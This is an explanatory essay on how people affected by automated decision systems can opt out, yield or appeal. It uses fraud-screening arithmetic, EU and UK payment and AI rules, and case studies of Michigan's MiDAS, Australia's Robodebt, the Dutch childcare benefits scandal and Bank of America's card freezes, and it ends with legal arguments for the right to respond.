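# Ways for people to yield to, appeal against or opt out of automated systems

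## What does it mean to yield to, appeal against or opt out of an automated system?

Automated systems now remove social media accounts, withhold payments, send police officers to particular people and, in war, help to pick targets. Yielding, appealing and opting out are ways the people affected can respond. Whether their response can change the result is a separate question from how a company or an army controls its own machines.

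An affected person is someone an automated system acts on, who is usually neither its user nor its operator, the organisation that runs it. The usual vocabulary has no settled term for this person. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing her accounts* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deleted a Toronto woman's accounts in September 2026, and that she could afterwards reach only the company's AI chatbots. Meta was the operator. The woman had been a user of Facebook but not of whatever deleted her accounts, so in the deletion she was an affected person. The roles are easier to separate in policing. An officer who receives a face-recognition match uses the system, the police force operates it, and the passer-by whose face triggered the alert is the affected person.

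Researchers distinguish between people who use a system and people affected by it, though they don't always draw the line in the same place. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, gave respondents separate definitions of the organisation that deploys a system, the user, and the "affected stakeholder", who is indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs. "Indirectly" seems the wrong word for someone whose bank has frozen their money. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) takes a more useful idea from value-sensitive design, a method for building ethical concerns into technology. The idea is that some people feel a system's effects without ever interacting with it. They have no login or button to press, so they can't respond through the system unless its operator gives them a way to do so.

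### Three channels, three moments

A channel is any way for an affected person to send the system or its operator a message that may change what the system does. A person opts out before the system decides, by refusing to let it handle their case at all, and ideally they can get the same service another way. A yield signal shows compliance or surrender while the system is acting, in order to stop or soften the action. An appeal comes after a decision and asks for it to be reconsidered.

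| | Opt-out (before) | Yield signal (during) | Appeal (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Usually none, short of leaving the platform | Deleting a post after a warning, before a penalty follows | Asking the platform to restore an account |
| Fraud blocking | A business skips the name check on a batch of payments | Answering the bank's questions while it holds a payment | Asking the bank to reopen a closed account |
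| Policing | Taking another street when a notice announces face-scanning cameras | Stopping and showing identification when officers arrive on an alert | Asking the force to remove a name from a watchlist |
| War | None for a soldier who stays in the fight | Surrendering | None against a lethal strike |

The gaps in the table have different causes. Nobody appeals a lethal strike, because the person with the grounds to appeal is dead. Relatives may win an inquiry or compensation, but neither reverses the decision. A channel can therefore protect a soldier only before the strike. For example, 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) describes three Russian soldiers who surrendered to a Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker and followed it to Ukrainian lines.

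Opt-outs work poorly when a system is meant to catch people who would use them to avoid detection. If a bank let every customer decline fraud screening, fraudsters could decline it too. The opt-outs that exist in this field are narrow. Under a European Union regulation on euro payments, banks must check whether the name a payer types matches the account number, and warn the payer if it does not. Customers other than consumers may opt out of that check when they submit payments in batches, and may opt back in at any time. Euro-area banks have had to follow these rules since 9 October 2025. Consumers cannot opt out under the regulation, but they have less need to, since the check cannot stop them from paying.

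A yield signal only works if the action lasts long enough to interrupt. The same European regulation gives an instant payment ten seconds, and if confirmation has not arrived by then, the payer's bank puts the money back. Nobody can answer a bank's questions in that time, which is a good reason to do the name check before the payer authorises anything. By contrast, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets a bank hold certain payments within the United Kingdom for up to four business days when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the payer. During the hold, the payer can supply what the bank asks for. This stretches the word "yielding" a little, since the bank suspects somebody else, but as in a police stop, the action pauses and what the person does next affects how it ends.

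Two related ideas are easy to confuse with an opt-out. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), a review of the field, describes proposals to let people contest a system's design before it is used. They often do this collectively, and if they fail, each person is as exposed to the system as before. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that government agencies have an "off-ramp", the ability to abandon an automated process that turns out not to allow effective challenges. The agency decides when to do this, and the people affected have no say.

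### Why accurate systems still flag so many innocent people

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently accurate system would make most of this unnecessary. The arithmetic goes against that.

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags and stops 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. It therefore stops 900 fraudulent payments and 4,995 honest ones. The software classifies 99.5% of all payments correctly, but about 85% of the payments it stops (4,995 of 5,895) are honest.

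Each of the 4,995 is a false positive, a case the system flags although the person has done nothing the system is meant to catch. They pile up because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a tiny error rate on the large group outweighs a high success rate on the small one. In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud caught and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, then the honest share of all flags is

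(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*].

Catching more fraud barely lowers the share of flags that fall on honest payments. Even if the software caught all 1,000 frauds, 83% of its flags would still be wrong. To bring that share down to half, the bank would have to cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to about 0.09%. The frequency of fraud matters just as much. If fraud were ten times as common, only about 35% of the same software's flags would be wrong, so an accuracy figure means little unless one also knows how common fraud is.

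In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts defended the company's latest software by saying that it gets 13% fewer cases wrong than its human moderators do and finds 10% more rule-breaking. If the invented bank improved by the same amounts, with the whole 13% coming off its false flags, it would flag about 4,346 honest payments and 990 fraudulent ones, and 81% of its flags would still be wrong. Real account bans may be much more or less accurate than this. Roberts's comparison gives neither the share of accounts that break the rules nor the split between wrongful bans and missed violations, so even if it is true, it doesn't show how many banned people did nothing wrong.

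False positives are also not the only problem. After a workshop on automated decisions in government, Landau and colleagues listed several others: poor training data, software that misstates the law, inaccurate records about the individual, and staff who misread the machine's recommendation. Better data and better training can reduce these. The list also includes probabilistic tools, which get a certain percentage of cases wrong even when no one makes a mistake. Repairing the system can't remove those errors, so the remaining option is to find the wrong cases one at a time.

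The same arithmetic makes a second check worthwhile. One in a thousand of all payments is fraudulent, but among flagged payments it is about one in seven. A second check with the same error rates as the first, and mistakes unrelated to the first's, would keep 810 of the 900 frauds flagged and only about 25 of the 4,995 honest payments, though it would let 90 more frauds through. This result depends mostly on the mistakes being unrelated, which is hard to achieve. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found only four that clearly described a checker independent of the thing it checked. A checker that uses the same model and the same evidence is likely to repeat the first verdict. The affected person often knows something that is in neither the model nor the record, such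 as the reason for an unusual payment.

How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. If it sends a text message asking whether the customer made the payment, 4,995 people lose a few seconds each, which the bank can reasonably consider a small burden. If it freezes an account on the day the rent is due, the same error rate is harder to justify.

### Oversight by staff and a channel for the affected person

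Putting staff in charge of an automated system helps with false positives, but it does not give the affected person a way to reach those staff. Oversight and a channel for reaching staff are separate features, and a system can have either one without the other.

The EU's AI Act treats the people who oversee a high-risk system differently from the people it acts on. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and stop the system. It makes no provision for a message from the person the system acts on. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match, but neither has to hear from the person being identified, and national or EU law can waive the requirement for policing and border control. *Article 86*, on the same site,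 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's part in them. An explanation may help someone to argue, but it does not by itself stop the system or the decision. The oversight rule does not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

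*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the word "oversight" for someone outside the normal decision process who can step in to correct it. An employee who has to click "approve" on every case is part of that process, and if they approve mechanically, no one is overseeing it. For human review to matter to an affected person, the reviewer also needs the evidence, time and authority to reverse the system's decision. Adding a human can even make a decision harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a person makes the final decision on a machine's advice, whoever wants to contest it must also work out how that person interpreted the advice.

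Shi and DiFranzo come closest to measuring the gap between monitoring agents and letting people contest what they do. Of the 63 documents they reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring or records of the agent's actions, and 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties. Only one clearly described contestability, which they defined as a person being able to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy. That document was a general design framework, not an account of a running agent. The figures cannot show how common channels for contesting decisions are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, a single coder did the main classification, and some channels may be undisclosed. They do suggest that builders give more attention to monitoring than to contestability. In one of the paper's examples, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel.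 The operator can have a complete log while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nowhere to ask for a correction.

A channel can also work without any human oversight of the case. For example, a bank's automatic text may ask a customer to reply "yes" to release a payment, which then goes through with no employee involved. For a small payment, that may be all anyone wants.

Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track the number and kinds of challenges they receive, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. Without these challenges, staff have to find the system's mistakes in its own records.

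### What a channel needs at a minimum

A channel has an effect only if the person knows of the action and can send a message, someone or something able to change the outcome receives the message, and the change comes in time to matter.

The British rules on held payments meet all four conditions, at least for the payer. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from them, normally by the end of the next business day after it received the order. The same bank asks the questions and decides whether to pay. The four-day limit keeps the hold from becoming a refusal by default, and the bank must cover any charges and interest that the delay causes. The rules may not meet even the first condition for the person waiting for the money, such as a seller whose customer's payment is held, because the bank is allowed to contact them but must notify only the payer.

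Landau and colleagues call notice an essential prerequisite and ask for two kinds, one to the public before an agency adopts a system and one to each individual whose case the system helped to decide. Only the public notice comes early enough for anyone to opt out. The US constitutional standard, which Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* quotes from the Supreme Court, requires notice to tell people that an action is pending and give them a chance to object.

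The recipient can be a person or software. Software that can release a payment meets the third condition, while an employee with no power over the account does not. The chatbots in the Toronto case would also fail it, since the woman said they could not resolve anything. The time condition varies most, since a bank customer may have days and a soldier under a drone perhaps seconds.

Scholars who write about appeals usually ask for more than the four conditions. The review *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which people are notified of the decision and of their right to contest it, given an explanation, and then offered a way to start a challenge that leads to a review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the reconsideration should be prompt and impartial and should end in an explanation and a remedy. The four conditions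 require less because they also have to cover surrender, and a surrendering soldier does not need a statement of reasons. The additions matter for an appeal because people who do not know why a system flagged them have to guess which facts would clear them.

Meeting the four conditions does not guarantee a fair hearing either. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with her husband, learned in March 2026 that Meta had marked their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Constantin reports that she appealed and a week later received the reply, "You cannot request another review of this decision." She had notice, a way to send a message and a reply within days, but she could not see whether the recipient had weighed her case and rejected it or had simply repeated the original judgement.

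## What happens when people cannot answer a fraud system's accusation?

Camille Hanson at least received a reply from Meta. Some people accused by fraud software never saw the accusation, others found no one who could withdraw it, and some answered in time but still lost their money. Courts, ombudsmen and regulators have examined four such systems and shown where each went wrong. Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands ran three of them, and Bank of America ran the fourth.

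### Michigan: no answer meant fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people who had drawn unemployment benefits had committed fraud, often with no employee involved. MiDAS followed logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, written by the agency. The system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the judge in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan against two of the agency's contractors.

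When an employer's wage records did not match what a claimant had told the agency, MiDAS flagged the discrepancy and sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If they did not answer, the rules produced a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that the error was unintentional, because MiDAS had no means of assessing intent.

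The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the misstatement was deliberate. They came with a bill for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, even though many people learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed. MiDAS next issued a demand for payment, then intercepted the person's tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

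The agency made some of these choices against the advice of CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company. CSG had encouraged it to find fraud more readily, and suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But CSG also wanted the form to state plainly that it concerned fraud and to say how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the old form's warning that a failure to reply would result in a fraud finding. CSG also wanted an examiner to review the software's recommendations, but rejecting one would have been harder than accepting it, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

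Kristen Mendyk misreported her wages while on benefits, which she said was a mistake. The agency sent its questionnaires and findings to her old address, which she accepted she should have updated. An agency witness believed an examiner had made the findings against her, but the system's log recorded them as batch processing, done in seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. By February 2014 her bill was $32,748, including a $22,702 penalty, and over the next two years the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

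According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested online within the deadline. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before deciding his protest. He sued on 9 September. On 30 September the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the notices because the agency had put them in an online account that he no longer opened after he stopped claiming benefits. The agency took his refund a month after he wrote to appeal. It rejected the appeal as late, but eventually ruled in his favour.

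The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they checked, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). They had checked fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. A fuller review, published in August 2017 in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, covered 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator.

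In most of these reversals, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was often right that it had found an overpayment but wrong to allege fraud, which multiplied the bill. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a fault in importing data that often left the system without all the information it needed to accuse anyone.

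The agency had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, about 7% of the total. Nobody appealed the other 93%, and the agency's own reviewers later overturned roughly 70% of those. The low appeal rate was therefore a very poor guide to MiDAS's accuracy. The 44% error rate in cases involving staff also suggests that adding staff to the process is not enough. Those cases may have differed from the ones the computer decided alone, but staff could make findings using the same logic trees, and the questionnaire gave them the same poor evidence.

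The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Michigan Public reported that a fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

Most of the corrections came through the courts. A federal lawsuit led the agency to suspend collection and review its findings, and Michigan banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that Bauserman and others could seek damages for the seizures. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

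In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to keep delaying collection while anyone appealed a fraud finding. A later case shows how narrow that promise was. The agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a settlement with workers whom it had ordered to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had protested or appealed in time. The settlement, worth $55 million and covering more than 23,000 workers, received final approval in May 2025.

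### Australia: a debt made by division

CSG had also recommended that Michigan spread a person's earnings evenly over time when neither employer nor claimant supplied good records. Australia used the same idea nationally, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the year. Before 2015, the welfare department used the annual figures to find mismatches, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones each year by asking the person or the employer for records. From 2015, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), the department stopped using its power to demand records in most cases, and people had to account for the mismatch themselves, online, for periods as far back as 2010. If they did not, or sent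 only part of the information, the department divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned.

Suppose someone earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting each fortnight that she earned nothing. The system takes the 13,000 dollars the tax office has on record for the year and spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, so it assigns her 500 dollars of income in every fortnight she was out of work.

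Under a simplified version of the real rules, the first 100 dollars a fortnight do not affect her benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. The system calculates that each payment was 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 200 dollars too high. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

If *Y* is the year's earnings, *F* the amount she can earn freely, *t* the rate at which the benefit falls and *n* the number of fortnights she spent on benefits with no earnings, the false debt is

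*n* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *F*),

as long as *Y*/26 is larger than *F* and the reduction is no bigger than the benefit itself. The better paid her job in the first half of the year, the more she appears to owe for the second. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, which is a poor description of people who move in and out of benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) makes the same point: many recipients worked casually, part-time or for part of the year, and the officials in charge should have known it.

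A mismatch was still a sensible reason to ask a question, but the department was wrong to turn an unanswered question into a debt. Some of the people who answered did owe money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the later class action had debts that the department eventually calculated from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

People had 21 days to respond to the initial robodebt letter. The Ombudsman of the time found that this "was not reasonable or fair" given how hard old records are to collect, according to YourLifeChoices' *Ombudsman slams robo-debt scheme*. Many did not know about the dedicated helpline and rang the general one, where staff did not fully understand the new system because the department had not trained them properly. The burden of proof had shifted to the people accused, who often needed payslips and bank statements from years earlier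 to disprove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had better access to this evidence, because it could have compelled employers and banks to produce it.

The government collected by cutting people's later benefits, taking their tax refunds, drawing on their bank accounts and hiring private debt collectors. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. The average amount recovered was nearly 2,000 dollars per person.

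Throughout the scheme, people could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body, which rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. The government continued the scheme despite these decisions and legal advice against averaging, some of it from the social services department's own lawyers in 2014, before the scheme began. A person who won at the tribunal could clear their own debt, but the government kept using averaging to raise debts against others. The tribunal did not always protect people, and Manthorpe found cases in which its final decision relied on averaging.

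The scheme ended only when a court case threatened the method itself. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged tax data could not establish Ms Amato's debt. The department then had to work out which other debts were affected, but it had never recorded how it calculated each one, so staff went through them by hand. They identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of those raised under the programme. The department kept collecting each debt until staff had classified it, partly because its software could not easily freeze only the debts under review. Manthorpe argued that it should have paused collection of them all, since a short delay in collecting a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an invalid one.

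Refunds followed in 2020, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth another 112 million dollars. The judge saw little evidence at that point that ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. Then a Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, published thousands of documents. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to seek review wherever government automates decisions, and that government not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it.

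The documents also allowed claimants to allege that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law, and the case reopened. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take 1,750 dollars without providing any evidence, whereas the first time they had to supply it themselves. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments for individually assessed losses will start in mid-2028.

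### The Netherlands: one missing paper, a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance, pay part of the cost themselves and settle the difference with the tax authority afterwards. From 2013 the tax authority used software to give applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the software had used whether applicants held Dutch nationality as an input, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employees who checked high-scoring files were not told why a file had scored highly. The employees made the decisions, but they could check the score only against the parent's paperwork.

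Besides using the score, the authority investigated whole childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of all their customers at once. In the case that brought the scandal to light, it halted payments in 2014 to hundreds of families who used a single childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families. Parents had sent in documents and were told that these were insufficient, but not what was missing. They then waited far longer than the law allowed for a decision on their objections.

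If a parent could not prove that she had paid all of her own share of the costs, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit for the year, often thousands of euros, rather than just the amount in doubt. If it also labelled her as having acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get an ordinary repayment plan, and the authority could deduct the debt from her other benefits. Unlike Robodebt, this rule held up in court for years. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. Appealing to an independent judge therefore did little to help parents, because the judge applied the same rule as the tax authority.

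Lawyers, journalists and two persistent members of parliament uncovered the facts. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and in January 2021 the government resigned. By then it had promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified.

### Bank of America: reporting a theft could freeze the card

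During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for California and several other states on prepaid debit cards. Criminals were defrauding these programmes, and California estimated its own losses at about 20 billion dollars, so the bank had good reason to screen its customers. Thieves were also draining the cards of genuine claimants, who rang the bank to report it.

Under US law, a bank that receives such a report must investigate, normally within 10 business days, or within 45 days if it credits the customer in the meantime. If the customer disputes a transaction as unauthorised, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order of July 2022, Bank of America replaced these investigations in autumn 2020 with an automated filter, a simple set of flags. When a customer's report triggered the filter, the bank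 rejected the claim and froze the card. It also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid.

Because of the filter, customers who asked the bank to reverse a theft could lose access to the rest of their money. To get a card unfrozen, customers spent hours on hold, and the bank sent some of them to their state's unemployment agency to prove their identity, although the agency could not always help. These customers had lost their jobs, and the money on the card was often all they had.

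A class action in California led to a court order in 2021 that stopped the bank from rejecting claims on the filter's result alone. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank 100 million dollars, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it 125 million. The bank also had to pay customers a lump sum and individually review the cases of those with further losses. The law had put the burden of proof on the bank from the beginning, but this did not help customers whose claims the bank had not investigated.

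### How a bank blocks a payment or an account today

An ordinary fraud check can be much less harsh than this. When someone pays, software compares the amount, device, location and recipient with the customer's past behaviour and gives the payment a risk score. The bank sets thresholds so that a low score lets the payment through, a medium score triggers an extra identity check, and a high score stops the payment. Under European rules, a payment firm may skip the extra identity check on an online card payment of up to 500 euros if its fraud rate on such payments is no more than 0.01%, and on one of up to 100 euros if the rate is no more than 0.13%.

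When a fraud system blocks a payment, the bank usually sends a text message or app prompt asking whether the customer made it. A "yes" is a yield signal that can lift the block in seconds. Most flagged payments are honest, so this simple question undoes most of the harm.

Asking a customer to confirm a payment only establishes who is making it. If a criminal has persuaded her to transfer her savings to a "safe account", she will sincerely answer "yes". Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to 85,000 pounds a case, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. That gives a bank a reason to doubt even a sincere "yes" and to hold the payment while it asks more questions, as British rules allow. Customers who know what they are doing will find this patronising, and some will miss a deadline because of it. Holding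 payments still seems worthwhile for large transfers to new recipients, where the loss is hard to reverse, but not for small or routine payments.

A bank that freezes a whole account may suspect the customer. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act, a bank that suspects it is holding criminal money reports this to the National Crime Agency, and it risks committing an offence if it makes a payment without the agency's consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse consent. If it does, the freeze lasts up to 31 more days, and a court can extend it for about another six months.

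During that time the bank often cannot tell the customer why the money is stuck. Its staff can be jailed for up to two years if they reveal that they have made such a report and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The rule is meant to stop money launderers from moving the rest of the money and destroying the records, but it also keeps innocent customers from getting an explanation. In a 2005 case, a company called Squirrell went to court to make NatWest unblock its account. The judge sympathised with the company, which was in effect unable to defend itself, but held that the bank had done what the law required.

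Parliament has since narrowed the freeze. Since January 2024, a bank that suspects part of a balance can hold back that part and let the customer use the rest. In July 2025 the government raised the sum below which a bank can process a payment on a suspect account without asking for consent, from 1,000 to 3,000 pounds, which may be enough to cover the rent. Neither change weakens an investigation much, because neither requires telling the customer anything.

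Secrecy also covers less than customers may assume. The British offence concerns the report and any investigation, so it does not justify a bank's refusal to explain a block caused by a mistyped name or an unusual purchase. American law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it does not make the underlying transactions and documents secret. A bank in either country can ask a customer where a deposit came from, as long as it asks the way it would ask anyone. An innocent customer can then provide useful evidence, such as a contract for the sale of a car, without knowing why the bank wants it.

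In Britain, a customer who cannot resolve the accusation can complain to the firm, which has 15 business days to answer most complaints about payments and eight weeks for other kinds. The customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman may take evidence from the bank in confidence and give the customer only an edited version or a summary. This lets somebody outside the bank check whether it had grounds for suspicion, reported the customer promptly and released the money once it could. The ombudsman can award up to £445,000 on complaints it receives from April 2025. However, it cannot release money that the National Crime Agency or a court is holding, and the customer still has to argue without knowing the full case against them.

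New British rules also cover account closures. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, which the customer needs to write a useful complaint. There are exceptions where the explanation would break the law or the bank suspects serious crime.

Firms can still fail to answer the phone. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to pay customers up to $120 million and a $55 million penalty over its handling of fraud. Cash App had published a customer service number that led to a recorded message.

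### What the cases have in common

In Michigan and Australia, the operators treated silence as an admission. Silence is very weak evidence when the letter has gone to an old address or an unused online account. Agencies do have a good reason to act on unanswered letters, since otherwise people who cheated could avoid the consequences by not replying, but the operators could have checked fairly easily whether their letters were arriving. The post office returned several of the agency's letters to Mendyk as undeliverable, beginning in December 2014, and the agency went on taking her money until July 2016.

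All four operators also put the loss on the affected person before anyone independent had looked at the case. How bad this is depends on what happens if the operator waits. A benefit debt from 2011 does not become much harder to collect because a tribunal takes three months over it, so Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands had little to gain by taking money during a dispute. Bank of America was in a more difficult position because money stolen from a prepaid card usually can't be recovered, and a bank that fully investigated before every freeze would have lost a good deal of money to thieves. That risk justifies a short freeze with a quick way to get it lifted, but not a freeze with no working phone line or the rejection of a theft report nobody has read.

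The software in these cases was simple, and more accurate software would have fixed only part of the problem. Averaging was a mathematical error, but the Dutch repayment rule was a legal interpretation that officials and judges applied by hand, and Michigan's staff made many of the same mistakes as its computer. In each case the operator had also written a rule that treated people with missing paperwork as guilty or in debt, and that rule would still have applied even with a more accurate score.

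Operators learned very little from successful challenges. Bauserman's protest and the Australian tribunal's rulings each showed that the system was failing, but nobody with power over the rule had to act on them. Outsiders with the money or stubbornness to challenge the whole scheme did so instead, which took years. MiDAS claimants did not receive compensation until more than ten years after the system started, and some Australians whose debts date from 2015 will still be waiting for theirs in 2028.

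## Should a system that acts on people have to let them respond?

Most lawyers and economists who have studied whether people should be able to respond to automated systems agree that somebody has to find and correct the systems' mistakes. Some doubt that the person affected is the right one to do it, even though the cases in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands seem to make it obvious that people should be able to respond.

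### What a response is good for

The affected person often knows something the operator doesn't. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and cost her federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one person chose to investigate. Taylor could presumably have pointed it out immediately if anyone had asked her.

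Operators can also get the law wrong without noticing. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code, and so make policy that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. One of her examples is Colorado's public benefits system, which contained distorted versions of official policy and kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A claimant's hearing may be the first time anyone compares the code with the law. But Citron was not confident that hearings would work, because people who receive no proper notice may never ask for one, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right.

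The possibility of an appeal may improve even the decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will decide better to avoid it, which gives society better decisions without the expense of hearing the appeals. This only works if the decision-maker dislikes being wrong, which software does not, so the operator has to face the pressure instead, through refunds, penalties or bad publicity. Michigan's agency felt little of that pressure while the penalties it collected were accumulating in a state fund.

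The arguments so far treat a person's response as a means to better decisions. Many lawyers add that whoever exercises power over a person owes that person a hearing, whether or not it improves the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) place a right to contest AI decisions in the American tradition of due process, the constitutional principle that government must follow fair procedures before it takes something from someone. They would extend the right to decisions by private companies.

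Huq doubts that respect for the person justifies a right to a human decision. A hurried official who assesses a stranger in a few minutes, and may take a dislike to her, is not obviously more respectful than a machine that does not judge her. He suggests that welfare claimants, who face a lot of stigma, might find the machine easier to deal with. This is a fair point about who should decide, but it is a weak argument against letting the person speak, since software can also take a statement.

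The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority hears them out, seems neutral and explains itself. Researchers call this procedural justice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies the idea to AI and argues that people may not accept even an accurate system, because they also ask what gives it the right to decide. It also argues that remedies should fix the rule as well as the outcome.

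People's acceptance of decisions can also serve the operator at their expense. A polite appeal process that never reversed anything might leave people content with wrong decisions. Platforms have copied the procedures of courts, most visibly in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* concedes that such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech but not its power to do so. Acceptance is therefore a good reason to offer a channel for responding only if the channel also corrects mistakes.

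### How an appeal can sort the wronged from the rest

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should hear appeals when it could spend the same money on better trials. He answered that the losing side has information about whether the court made a mistake. If the people who appeal are mostly those the court wronged, the second tribunal hears a small set of cases in which mistakes are likely, whereas better trials cost more in every case.

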